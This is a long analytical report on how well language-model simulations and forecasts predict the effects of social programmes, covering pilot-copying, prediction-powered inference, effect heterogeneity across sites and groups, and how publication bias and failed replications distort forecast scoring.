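In these trials, a model with information about effects beyond the pilot's results would score about the same as a model without it, so the scores don't prove that models trained on a pilot have no such information. The better evidence for copying is that the predicted effects followed the pilot's, including its mistakes. The models trained only on related studies also clearly failed in Sweden, where their errors were two to five times the largest that chance would plausibly produce.

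An official who hears that a model's forecast "agreed with the trial" should ask how well the pilot's raw numbers, or a forecast of no effect, would have matched the trial's result.

### Realistic people, wrong effects

Batistoni and colleagues found that models trained on the Swedish pilot predicted fairly well which individuals would get vaccinated, with a squared error 15% to 17% lower than if everyone in an arm were given the same probability. The same models missed most of the payment's effect, because that effect is very small compared with the differences between people. Missing a 5-point effect entirely adds only about 0.002 to the Brier score, so choosing a model for its accuracy on individuals barely tests whether it predicts the treatment's effect.

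Li and Ji found that choosing prompts for realism can do harm. In their climate experiments, they chose prompts by how well the simulated answers matched those of 5,093 people in the control group. These people had received no treatment, so the comparison contained no information about effects. Anyone preparing a simulation before a trial also lacks this information.

The winning prompt showed the model the answers of six similar people. It raised the average error in effects on environmental action from 16.4 to 36.7 points on a 100-point scale for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and from 8.4 to 44.2 for Claude 3 Haiku. The prompt that had models reason from values to beliefs to behaviour reduced the error in effects in eight of nine cases, though it made beliefs and actions far too consistent. Researchers selecting prompts for realism would not reliably have chosen it.

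Realistic answers were no better as a guide to where the effects could be trusted. Across countries, the correlation between errors in individual answers and errors in effects was only 0.10. For GPT-4o-mini, only three countries were among both the ten with the most realistic answers and the ten with the most accurate effects. The effects for single countries are noisy, with about 80 people per group on average, which would weaken any correlation. Li and Ji also found no consistent relationship in two further experiments with 20,785 people in all. So a ministry that checks a simulation against its own national survey learns little about whether the simulation can predict the effects of a new campaign.

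### When simulated people could replace real ones

According to Hullman and colleagues, researchers can replace human answers with simulated ones only if the model did not see the experiments in training and its errors are unrelated to whatever the researchers are comparing. The second condition is much harder to meet than it sounds, because errors that cancel out on average can still distort a comparison between groups. For example, simulated test scores may be too high in one arm of a trial and too low in the other.

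High accuracy doesn't remove the problem. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which a model's yes-or-no labels were 90% accurate. A regression using these labels was off by about 30%, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Researchers can check for such errors only by collecting human data on the same comparison, and once they have enough, they no longer need the simulation as a substitute.

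### Correcting predictions with a small human sample

A method called prediction-powered inference has weaker requirements. Researchers measure the outcome for some people and have a model predict it for everyone, including those they measured. They estimate the effect from the human data and use the predictions only to make that estimate more precise.

In this invented example, a health ministry texts a random half of 1,600 people but can afford to check vaccination records for only 400 of them.

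| | Message | No message | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records, 400 people | 46% | 40% | 6 points |
| Predictions, same 400 people | 75% | 55% | 20 points |
| Predictions, other 1,200 people | 73% | 57% | 16 points |

The calculation has three steps.

1. Take the effect in the records, which is 6 points. It is unbiased but noisy.
2. Compare the model's predicted effects for the two sets of people, 20 and 16 points. The message was the same, so the gap of 4 points comes from who happened to be in each group. Among the 400, the lottery seems to have put people who were already keen on vaccination into the message group a little too often, which would also have inflated the effect in the records.
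3. Subtract part of that gap from the effect in the records.

As a formula, this is

corrected effect = recorded effect − λ × (predicted effect for measured people − predicted effect for the others)

The weight λ depends on how closely the predictions track the outcomes. If the two are unrelated, λ is close to zero and the human estimate barely changes. With λ = 0.5, the corrected effect is 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4 points.

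The model's forecasts of the effect in this example, 16 and 20 points, are far too high, but the exaggeration cancels out. If it had predicted 26 and 30 points instead, the corrected effect would still be 4 points.

According to Hullman and colleagues, the method also requires the measured people to come from the same population as the others, unless researchers reweight them to match it. The model must not have trained on either set, which is why Batistoni and colleagues kept the pilot separate from the labelled sample. Even when these conditions are met, the method is right only on average over many samples, and in any one study the correction can move the estimate away from the truth.

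### How much the correction gained

The value of the predictions depends on their correlation with the outcomes, ρ, after allowing for what the trial's own analysis already takes into account. With three unmeasured people for every measured one, as in the example and in Batistoni and colleagues' design, the measured sample is worth

1 / (1 − 0.75ρ²)

times its actual size. At a correlation of 0.4, the ministry's 400 people would be worth about 455. Doubling the value of the sample would take a correlation of about 0.82. The models trained on the Swedish pilot reached 0.29 to 0.39.

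The largest gain in Sweden was 15%, equivalent to adding about 250 people to the labelled sample of 1,657. That narrows a confidence interval by about 7%, so a margin of plus or minus 4 points becomes 3.7. Without a language model, an ordinary regression using four questions about attitudes to vaccines gained 9% to 15%, and came within 3 percentage points of the best model in every arm.

Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers replaced each predicted probability with a simulated yes or no. For the models trained on the pilot, the average gain fell from 10% to 2%. Turning a 70% chance of vaccination into a single simulated decision discards useful information about the person and adds noise. The models were therefore more useful for predicting probabilities than for simulating individual people's decisions.

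In Ghana, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. Whether people got vaccinated depended largely on their village, and the participants' demographic details didn't indicate which villages had high vaccination rates. Spreading the same number of measured people over 134 villages instead of 45 would have helped far more, cutting the standard error by 31% to 41%.

Two earlier applications that Hullman and colleagues describe brought similarly modest gains. In one, adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas helped no more than adding 1,275 human decisions would have. In the other, which used social surveys, the gain was up to 14%. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have collected enough human data to correct a model would be just as happy using that data alone. For a cheap online survey, they probably would. If every outcome requires a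 blood test or a visit to a remote village, needing a tenth fewer participants could justify the extra work, though asking a few well-chosen questions at the start of the trial may reduce the sample as much.

### Measuring and forecasting

Recht's more basic objection is that simulated participants blur the difference between measuring something that exists and forecasting a result that hasn't happened yet. A simulated trial looks like a measurement because it has participants, answers and a sample size. The 45-point effect predicted for Sweden, for example, came from 4,972 simulated Swedes, and the large sample doesn't make it a measurement.

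Recht (2026), in *Limits to Simulated Growth*, accepts that a prediction system that passes its tests doesn't have to model people accurately, but warns that its success tempts people to treat the simulation as a way to understand behaviour without talking to anyone. Recht compares this to the computer models of Jay Forrester, an engineer who in 1971 blamed the decline of inner cities partly on job training and low-cost housing. Users could adjust the settings and watch a simulated city respond, which made the results feel more trustworthy than they were.

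The best reply is to use simulated answers to supplement human data rather than replace it. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) agree that replacement is unreliable and treat predictions as extra measurements inside a randomized trial. Researchers observe outcomes for some participants and have predictions for all of them. The estimators are unbiased for the average effect whether or not the simulated answers are valid measurements. Zhu and colleagues found that adding simulated answers sometimes improved estimates even when the human sample overrepresented certain groups.

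This answers Recht for researchers who are running a trial, but not for an official who wants advice because there is no trial. For that official, a simulation is a forecast, and the relevant evidence is how well similar forecasts have predicted effects.

### Why direct forecasts have done better

By that standard, Vivalt's direct forecasts do much better, with a mean squared error about half that of always predicting zero. The method is probably one reason. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) distinguishes prompts that tell a model to be a participant from prompts that ask it to predict, as an expert, what participants will do. It expects expert prompts to gain ground as developers train models more heavily to follow instructions. A model prompted as an expert can also draw on research about similar programmes, which a model playing a 30-year-old Swede is supposed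 to ignore.

The studies also used different models. Vivalt used leading models from 2025 and 2026 and let them reason at length. Batistoni and colleagues used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, switched off reasoning mode where there was one, and also used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Better models may also improve simulations. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) simulated 522 people who rated the accuracy of news headlines with or without a credibility label. The label explained about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings and 0.2% in GPT-5.2's, but 16.8% in those of a small Llama model. However, this was a survey experiment, like most of those in the *Nature* study, and predicting a rating is probably easier than predicting whether someone will visit a clinic.

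The scores also make the two sets of results look more different than they are. The Swedish outcome has a standard deviation (SD) of a little over 40 percentage points, so the no-effect rule's typical error of 2.3 points is about 0.05 SD, and its mean squared error is about 0.003. GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error on Vivalt's newest papers was 0.021. By that measure, the rule looks seven times as accurate as Astra, even though it uses no information about the Swedish trial, because the Swedish effects were small. Vivalt could also average over 21 papers, which makes an advantage over the rule much easier to detect than in one trial.

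Researchers can no longer settle the matter by asking Astra about the Swedish payment, because the result may well be in its training data. Batistoni and colleagues recommend registering simulated predictions before a trial begins, and researchers could register direct forecasts alongside them. Settling the matter would take a series of such trials, because in a single trial the size of Sweden's, even a perfect forecast might not beat a forecast of no effect.

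## Effects that differ between groups and places

A forecast that matched the Swedish result exactly would describe only Swedish adults under 50 in 2021. An official elsewhere needs to know the effect on a different population, which may not be the same. Researchers call treatment effects that differ between groups, places or times heterogeneous. Most scores for AI forecasts measure how well a model predicts the average effect among a trial's participants, but a government almost never rolls a programme out to exactly those people.

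### An average that fits nobody

Suppose a new reading course raises scores by 0.30 SD for pupils who speak the national language at home, but lowers them by 0.10 SD for the other pupils, who can't follow it and miss their usual lessons. If the trial has equal numbers of each, the average effect is 0.10 SD. A model that forecasts 0.10 SD is right about the average, although the course does not have that effect on either group.

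The average effect in any other district depends on its mix of pupils:

effect = 0.30 × (share who speak the language at home) − 0.10 × (share who don't)

The course raises scores by 0.22 SD in a district where 80% of pupils speak the language at home, but lowers them by 0.02 SD in one where only 20% do. An official can calculate these effects only if the researchers recorded which language pupils speak at home, and only if each group responds the same way in both districts.

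Trials measure the effects on groups less precisely than the overall effect. With 1,600 pupils, the standard error is 0.05 SD for the whole trial, 0.07 for each half, and 0.10 for the difference between the halves. The trial would show that the two groups respond differently, since the gap of 0.40 SD is four standard errors. But the 95% interval for the second group would run from about −0.24 to 0.04 SD, so the trial wouldn't establish that the course harms that group. Researchers need four times as many people to measure a difference between two groups as precisely as the overall effect.

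Home language varies between people at the same site, but other conditions, such as the local job market or the quality of the school administration, are the same for everyone there, so a trial at one site can't measure how they change the effect. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (2026) points out that trials often have fewer sites than site conditions that could matter. In one example, a trial has six sites, and scholars have suggested more than six such conditions. However many people are recruited at those sites, several explanations will fit all six results equally well but predict different effects in a seventh place.

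Effects can also change over time at the same site. A job-training course may do more for people who finish it while employers are hiring than for those who finish in a recession.

Researchers can plan for differences between sites when they choose where to run trials. *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (2024) assumes a limit on how much the effects at any two sites can differ. If similar sites have similar effects, it makes sense to spread the trials out so that every place where the policy might apply resembles at least one trial site.

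### How well earlier studies predict the next one

The largest body of evidence on whether results transfer between places comes from AidGrade. According to *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us*, Vivalt founded this non-profit in 2012 to collect the results of development programmes. In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2020) used the collection to examine how much the results of one kind of programme vary between studies. The paper covers 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of programme, including bed nets, school meals, cash transfers, microfinance and rural electrification. Of these evaluations, 474 were randomized trials, according to Vivalt's 2019 slides on the work.

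Vivalt grouped results by programme and outcome, for example the effect of conditional cash transfers on school enrolment. Within each group, the model is

result of a study = μ + (true effect in that study − μ) + sampling error

where μ is the average true effect across studies. The standard deviation of the middle term, τ, measures how much true effects differ between studies. In a blog post, Vivalt argues that τ² is the right basis for judging how a similar programme might fare elsewhere. If the true effects are normally distributed and μ is known, the chance that the effect in a new place has the same sign as the average depends only on the ratio of μ to τ. With an average of 0.10 SD and a τ of 0.05 SD, the chance is 98%. With the same average and a τ of 0.20 SD, it is 69%.

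In practice, the chance that one study will accurately predict another's effect is usually low. *Generalisability*, a chapter of an online guide to trial design, cites published figures showing that, for the typical programme and outcome, one study correctly predicts the sign of another's effect 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A naive prediction of the effect's size is likely to be off by about 249%, so for an effect of 0.10 SD the typical error is about 0.25 SD.

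The slides contain more detail but use an earlier version of the analysis, in which the first figure was 67%. Sampling error accounted for only 9% of the variation in results, so larger trials would not have made the studies agree. One could predict the sign of the effect at least 90% of the time for only three pairs of programme and outcome: bed nets and malaria, conditional cash transfers and enrolment, and text-message reminders and attendance. For most outcomes of microfinance and financial literacy training, the prediction was barely better than chance. Programmes with large average effects also tended to have the most variable results. Of the 19 pairs with the largest averages, 13 were in the most variable third.

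In the 2026 study of AI forecasts, Vivalt used the same collection to calculate how accurately an official could have predicted each study's result by averaging the results of the other studies on the same programme and outcome. The table compares that accuracy with the accuracy of forecasts for the 21 newest papers in the 2026 study.

| Forecast | Studies predicted | Median error (SD) | Mean error (SD) | MSE |
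|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of other studies of the same programme | AidGrade collection, 47 programme-outcome pairs | 0.093 | 0.170 | 0.095 |
| Average of the other papers, whatever their subject | 21 papers from 2026 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 papers from 2026 | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |

A median error of 0.093 SD is nearly as large as the effect of many social programmes. The root-mean-square error is 0.31 SD (an MSE of 0.095), more than three times the median, so a minority of studies had results very different from the earlier ones.

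The effects in the AidGrade collection are larger than those in the 2026 papers, so the errors are larger too. Vivalt therefore also rescaled the AidGrade effects to the typical size of those in the 2026 papers, which lowers the MSE for the average of earlier studies to 0.035. Astra's MSE is still 40% lower, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The rescaled figures also imply that averaging earlier studies of the same programme has an MSE only about 12% lower than always forecasting zero. On its own set of papers, Astra's MSE was 47% lower than always forecasting zero. One plausible reason is that Astra was given a description of the place, the participants and the planned programme, while a plain average treats all sites alike.

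Statistical adjustment for such details hasn't helped much. For each programme and outcome, Vivalt looked for the single study characteristic that best explained the differences between results. It reduced the variance between studies by about 10% in the median case and 20% on average. In the slides, the best characteristic removed two thirds of the variance in deworming's effect on weight but only 4% for height. (There were nine studies for weight and 13 for height. With so few, the best of many characteristics can fit well by luck.)

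For a ministry, the most relevant characteristic is who runs the programme. The published paper found smaller effects for government-run programmes than for those run by academics or non-governmental organisations, even after accounting for sample size. In the slides, the gap is roughly 0.05 to 0.06 SD. An official who reads that a charity's programme raised scores by 0.10 SD should expect perhaps half as much from a government version, although governments may also choose different programmes or places. When asking an AI system about a programme, the official should say who will run it and on what scale, because the trials the system learned about may have had much more careful staff.

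The economist John List calls this kind of shrinkage at scale a "voltage drop". Some apparent drops have another cause. *Generalisability* cites a comparison by DellaVigna and Linos in which nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals and by 1.4 points in trials run by two government "nudge units". Selective publication in the journals, not worse nudging by governments, explained about 70% of that gap.

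The economist Rachel Glennerster considers generalisability much less of a problem than Eva Vivalt does and isn't convinced by Vivalt's way of measuring it, according to *Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show 'evidence-based' development isn't all it's cut out to be?*, an online discussion of an interview with Vivalt. Vivalt replied that differing averages don't mean "everything is terrible", and that no single number can summarise how well results carry over.

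One reason to doubt the measure is that a label such as "performance pay" can cover a bonus of a few dollars in one country and a month's salary in another, so part of τ reflects differences between programmes rather than places. Someone who knows these details should be able to predict better than the average does. Vivalt tried to record them, but the papers often reported too little detail for the analysis. Readers also can't tell from a single trial how well its result will apply elsewhere. Across groups of studies, Vivalt found a correlation of 0.54 between the average spread within studies and the variance between them, but the relationship was much noisier for individual studies.

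### Job training and 327 million taxpayers

Researchers can measure effects at many more sites if they don't need a trial at each one. Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, did this for job training in the United States, where trials have covered fewer than 1% of roughly 5,000 programmes. They linked the records of 105,216 trainees to the tax records of 327 million adults. Their "digital twin" of a trainee is a prediction of what that person would have earned without the course. The method uses machine learning on administrative data and doesn't involve a chatbot, so its accuracy isn't evidence of how good a chatbot's advice on job training is.

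The method has four steps.

1. Train a model on people who did not take a course to predict later earnings from work history, industry, demographics and neighbourhood.
2. Use it to predict what each trainee would have earned without the course.
3. Compare this with what the trainee really earned, using a second model of who enrols to adjust for differences between trainees and others.
4. Compare the estimated effects with those from 37 randomized trials of 24 programmes, run between 2000 and 2019.

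The estimates closely matched the trial results. Their typical error was about as large as the trials' own and 60% smaller than that of the simpler statistical methods used in earlier work.

Earlier researchers mostly used trials to test whether such estimates were biased, and concluded that they were. Chetty and colleagues assume that some bias remains, because tax records don't show things like motivation, and use the trials to estimate how large it tends to be. They can then allow for that bias at sites that never had a trial.

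In an invented example, the method estimates that a course raises yearly earnings by $3,000, with a standard error of $500. If chance is the only source of error, the 95% interval is about $2,000 to $4,000. Suppose the comparison with trials shows that bias is zero on average but varies between programmes with a standard deviation of $1,000. The combined standard error is then √(500² + 1,000²), or about $1,120, and the interval widens to about $800 to $5,200, which gives an official a much more accurate picture of the uncertainty.

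Chetty and colleagues then applied the method to sites and enrolment years outside the trials. Effects on earnings varied substantially between locations and over time, even within one programme. The gains were largest where programmes placed more participants in the sector they had trained for, and these gains lasted after people left their first job. A city that copies a successful course without its links to employers might therefore get little for its money.

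Some of the variation between sites could be variation in bias, for instance if one city's course attracts unusually motivated people. The intervals allow for this only if bias at the new sites resembles bias in the 37 trials, and programmes that agree to a trial may be unusual. (Chetty also leads Opportunity Capital, an organisation that builds on these methods to invest in training programmes.)

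The same kind of validation would work for AI forecasts. Researchers can measure a chatbot's errors across many trials and report the distribution of those errors with its next forecast. Chetty and colleagues' method needs a programme that has already run, because it starts from what trainees earned and predicts only what they would have earned otherwise. A chatbot has a harder task when an official asks about a new proposal, because there are no participants to observe.

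### What language models miss about who benefits

Social scientists distinguish a main effect, such as a message raising support on average, from an interaction, where the effect depends on something else. Examples of interactions are a message that persuades young people but not old people, and the school course described earlier. A model's record on predicting interactions is therefore some evidence of whether it can predict who will benefit, although many interactions in psychology are between two parts of an experiment rather than between a treatment and a group.

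Simulations have a clearly worse record on interactions than on main effects. In an early version of Cui and colleagues' simulated replications, which covered 154 experiments, GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions (cited in Panfilova, Bolshev and colleagues, *The AI interviewer*, 2026). Hoq and Weninger give the later range as 73% to 81% of main effects and 46% to 63% of interactions. The gap was even wider in *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), which tested published findings about media. Simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%) but only six of 22 interactions (27%).

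Model error is only part of the reason that models fail to reproduce interactions. Replications with human participants also reproduce interactions less often than main effects, partly because interactions need such large samples. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of detecting its main effect, and the true interaction is just as large. An exact repetition with new people would find the interaction statistically significant only about 29% of the time. Some of the published interactions were probably flukes too, and a model that fails to reproduce those is right. These results therefore don't show that models are worse than human experts at predicting interactions, but they do show that a good score on average effects isn't enough reason to trust a model's claims about who benefits.

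A model can also get the average result right without simulating a realistic range of people. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), the best of 11 models reproduced nearly all the main conclusions of nine laboratory experiments on business decisions, but not the distribution of people's choices.

### Opinions and responses

Most tests of how models represent groups concern opinions. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Pew Research Center's simulated Americans tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) adds that errors were especially common for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

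*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models exaggerated group differences on some topics and understated them on others, so dividing every difference by a fixed number wouldn't correct the errors. Different models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways on the same question. Overall, the models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. They were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities, who are often the people social programmes are meant to reach. On some questions, the models erased real differences in access to services, which an official planning a clinic would want to know about.

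Errors about groups can cancel in the total. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* recalls an earlier test in which simulated samples came within four percentage points of the whole population's answers to common political questions. For subgroups the average error was 10 points, and it could reach 30 for the smallest. (Part of that is noise in the human data, since a group of 40 people has a margin of error of about 15 points. Verasight is also a survey firm with an interest in the continued use of human respondents.)

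Giving the model more information about each person doesn't reliably solve the problem. A digital twin here is a simulated version of one real person, built from that person's earlier answers or other data. This use of the term is unrelated to its use for Chetty's tax records. Pew's simulated Americans were digital twins. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study that found such twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they were modelled on. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, report four experiments for Verasight. One system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Polls on the president are common in models' training data, so the twins may have contributed little to the good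 result. More data and bigger models didn't help.

None of this directly measures how well models predict a group's response to a programme. In the invented example below, a ministry tests a text message about vaccination on equal numbers of rural and urban residents. The figures are the percentages of residents who intend to get vaccinated, without and with the message.

| | Rural | Urban | Average effect |
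|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 40 → 50 (+10) | 60 → 58 (−2) | +4 |
| Model 1 | 40 → 44 (+4) | 60 → 64 (+4) | +4 |
| Model 2 | 20 → 30 (+10) | 80 → 78 (−2) | +4 |

Model 1 predicts both groups' initial intentions and the average effect exactly, but it implies that the ministry should text everyone. Model 2 overstates the initial gap between rural and urban residents threefold, so it would do terribly in a test like Pew's, but it correctly implies that only rural residents should get the message. The ministry should therefore prefer Model 2, even though a pollster should prefer Model 1.

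Real models can make both kinds of error, and in Li and Ji's experiment one kind did not reliably predict the other. Pew's and Ratto's results are therefore good reasons not to use a model in place of poor or minority citizens in a consultation, but they are only weak evidence about whether a model can predict how a programme will affect those citizens.

### The missing tests

Pew and Ratto studied only North Americans, and there is little direct evidence about other populations. Li and Ji's experiment covers many countries but only older, small models, and the Ghanaian vaccination trial was too noisy to support firm conclusions. The 36 papers in Vivalt's study include work from Kenya, India, Sierra Leone, Peru and Brazil, but Vivalt doesn't report accuracy by region. Models are trained on far more text about rich countries than about poor ones, so their errors may well be larger for poor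 countries. Splitting the existing forecasts by region would be an easy first check, even if the samples are small.

Vivalt's questions mix subgroup effects with overall effects. A model can do well on the subgroup questions by forecasting the same effect for every group, as Model 1 does, because the overall effect is often a decent guess for each group. A useful test would score the predicted difference between groups and compare the model with a rule that always predicts no difference.

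Ordinary trials are too small to test well whether a model can predict how effects differ between groups. Suppose that true differences between two equal groups are typically 0.05 SD. In a trial with 1,600 people, predicting no difference gives a mean squared error (MSE) of 0.0125, of which 0.0100 is sampling noise. Even perfect forecasts would reduce the MSE by only 20%, so it would take a great many trials to distinguish a model that predicts the differences well from one that always predicts none. With 64,000 people, perfect forecasts would reduce the MSE by about 90%, so a few very large trials would be a far better test than dozens of ordinary ones.

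## When the original result does not hold up

The tests so far mostly treat a trial's published result as correct, apart from sampling noise. But when other researchers repeat a study, they often find a much smaller effect or none. In those cases, a model can score well by predicting an original result that would mislead anyone who acted on it. This problem especially affects language models, because they learn from published research and researchers usually score them against it too. If the training data and the test results contain the same errors, the scores can't reveal them.

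### How often published findings replicate

In April 2026, 865 researchers released the main results of Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), used new data to retest 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. By the most common criterion, a statistically significant effect in the same direction, 49% of the papers replicated. The median effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, equivalent to a fall from about 0.52 to 0.20 SD when comparing two groups of equal size.

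The 49% depends heavily on the measure of success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 29% to 75%. A failed replication also doesn't show that there is no effect. The typical replication was almost certain to detect an effect as large as the original one, but the effects being tested were usually smaller. With the median sample of 545 people, the chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10 is only about 65%. So even if every effect were that size, about a third of such replications would fail.

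Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) conclude in *Evaluation of replication success* that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to settle whether a finding replicated. They prefer to combine the two studies into one estimate, after correcting for the original's statistical significance. When there is no true effect, for example, a plain weighted average of an original study with 218 people and a replication with 215 overstates the correlation by 0.08 on average, while their best method is off by only 0.002. In SCORE's data, the combined estimates were much closer to the replications than to the originals, but 59% to 81% of the pairs, depending on the method, still gave evidence of some effect. Many of these effects therefore seem to be real but much smaller than published.

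SCORE covered quantitative research of any kind, and its main results don't separate trials from other designs, so none of these figures is a failure rate for randomized trials of social programmes. The results do separate replications by data source. Of the 98 papers tested with new data, 48% replicated, compared with 51% of the 66 tested with existing data. Cost and feasibility also influenced which studies the teams repeated, and few teams could afford to rerun a trial of cash grants in hundreds of villages.

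The original studies were also small, with a median of 206 participants. In a simple experiment of that size, an estimate has to exceed about 0.27 SD to be significant, whereas 0.05 SD is enough in a trial with 6,400 people. A large trial with a pre-registered main outcome leaves much less room for exaggeration, so it would be wrong to assume that half of such trials would fail to replicate. There is little direct evidence on their actual failure rate. A journal retracted one paper whose title said that high replicability of new findings "is achievable" (*Retraction Note*, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2024).

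### Why significant results are too large

Suppose a tutoring programme truly raises test scores by 0.10 SD, and many teams test it in trials of about 625 pupils, each with a standard error of 0.08 SD. To be significant at the usual 5% level, a result has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or about 0.157 SD. The true effect is well below that, so a trial gets a significant positive result only when chance pushes its estimate up far enough, which happens in about 24% of trials.

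If journals publish only those trials, the average published effect is

0.10 + 0.08 × φ(0.71) / [1 − Φ(0.71)] ≈ 0.20 SD

where 0.71 is the distance from the true effect to the threshold in standard errors, φ is the height of the normal curve at that point, and Φ is the area to its left. The published effect is twice the true one, although every team ran an honest trial and reported it correctly.

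Publication bias is the tendency of journals and authors to favour some results, usually significant ones. Tyner and colleagues checked every claim in 200 papers and estimated that 90% of 3,066 results were significant. If the papers had reported everything their authors tested, and those tests had succeeded at the tutoring trials' rate of 24%, the share would have been far lower.

Suppose one forecaster has read the published trials and predicts 0.20 SD for the next trial, while another knows the true effect and predicts 0.10 SD. The table shows their mean squared errors (MSE).

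| Forecast | MSE against published trials | MSE against all trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 SD | 0.0015 | 0.0164 |
| 0.10 SD | 0.0123 | 0.0064 |

When forecasts are scored against published trials, the forecaster who is wrong about the programme has an error one eighth as large as that of the forecaster who is right. If the programme is worth its price only when it raises scores by at least 0.15 SD, the forecaster with the smaller error will recommend it, and the ministry will lose money on it.

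Subtracting the noise in the trials makes the comparison worse. The squared standard error is 0.0064, so the corrected MSE of the 0.20 forecast is about −0.005, although a true MSE cannot be negative. The correction assumes that results scatter freely around the true effect, but selective publication has removed the lower results. A clearly negative corrected MSE can therefore indicate publication bias as well as leakage.

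Vivalt's test of AI forecasts is less exposed to this problem because its questions came from pre-registrations. Some selection may remain, since authors could leave out a disappointing outcome, which would then drop out of the test. Teams may also take longer to write up a trial that found no effect.

The slopes of 0.86 to 0.90 in that test are encouraging. If models had repeated effects twice as large as the true ones, and the new results were unbiased, the slopes would have been about 0.5. But if the new results were inflated too, a model that repeated inflated effects could still have a slope close to 1. Comparing the forecasts with trials whose authors committed to publishing every registered outcome would help to show whether this happened.

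### One significant result is weak evidence

Even without publication bias, we couldn't take a single significant result at face value. If journals published every tutoring trial in the example, the significant ones would still average 0.20 SD. Readers could then combine them with the other trials, which average about 0.07 SD, to get the right answer. But an AI system that bases its advice on the most striking study of a programme would still give the inflated figure.

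Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimate the chance that a result that only just reaches the 5% threshold would be significant again in a study of the same size. If the true effect equalled the published estimate, the chance would be 50%. Because such estimates are usually too large, it is only 25% for laboratory experiments in economics, 22% in psychology, and 10% for social-science experiments published in *Science* and *Nature*.

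For randomized trials in top economics journals, which include large field experiments, the chance of replication is 34%. This figure is more relevant to social programmes than SCORE's overall rate, but it applies only to results right at the significance threshold. Results with lower p-values are more likely to replicate, but in laboratory economics a result needs a p-value below 0.00006 to have an 80% chance. Vu and Faridani attribute the low figures mainly to small samples. Publication bias doesn't change the chance of replication at a given p-value, because journals that select on the p-value treat all results with the same p-value alike.

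They also calculate how much a replication should change a reader's mind. For a barely significant result in laboratory economics, the chance that the true effect is close to zero is 16% before any replication. A successful replication lowers it to 2%, but a failed one raises it to only 21%, since small studies often miss real effects. An official who learns that one small replication failed should expect a smaller effect, but shouldn't conclude that the programme does nothing.

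### Can people or machines tell which findings will fail?

A model could avoid much of this trouble if it could identify which published findings to distrust. SCORE tested how well people and machines do this. In one project, Replication Markets, people filled in surveys and traded shares that paid out according to the replication results. In the other, repliCATS, groups discussed each claim, and the researchers then combined the group members' forecasts.

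*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) checked both projects' forecasts against 37 replications. The most accurate version of the Replication Markets forecasts classified 76% of the findings correctly, and the most accurate version from repliCATS classified 78%, a difference of one study. The median versions were right 73% and 68% of the time, respectively. These median figures are a better guide to future accuracy, because a version chosen as the best after the results are known may have been partly lucky. With only 37 replications, the 95% interval around 78% runs from about 63% to 89%. Both methods still did better than chance, since given one finding that replicated and one that did not, they typically rated the first more highly about 76% of the time.

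The automated methods did worse. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that none of SCORE's three was consistently effective. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues explain in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (2026) that the teams designed these systems to predict human experts' assessments. The systems partly reproduced the pattern of human judgments but couldn't separate findings that replicated from those that didn't, so a system can apparently learn how sceptical experts tend to be without learning which findings warrant scepticism.

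Earlier results had looked better. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (2019) reported 70% accuracy for a statistical model, tested on studies held back from its training. That model covered only laboratory experiments, whereas SCORE's claims came from many fields and study designs. In *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*, the newsletter AI Snake Oil criticised a different model because its developers had trained it on 388 papers and then used it to rate more than 14,000, many from very different journals and subfields. Even small differences between the training papers and the new ones can greatly change such a model's accuracy.

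### Three rounds of a public challenge

In 2025, the Center for Open Science, which coordinated SCORE's replications, launched a public competition to predict replication results automatically. Teams received data from earlier replications and gave each new claim a probability of replicating. The Center compared their Brier scores with 0.25, the score for predicting 50% every time. The table uses each team's best model in each round, so it somewhat overstates how well the teams' models performed overall.

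| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Share of claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Gap in replication rate between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths | 4 points | about 45 points | 32 points |

To see why the scores rose and fell, it helps to split the Brier score into three parts:

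Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

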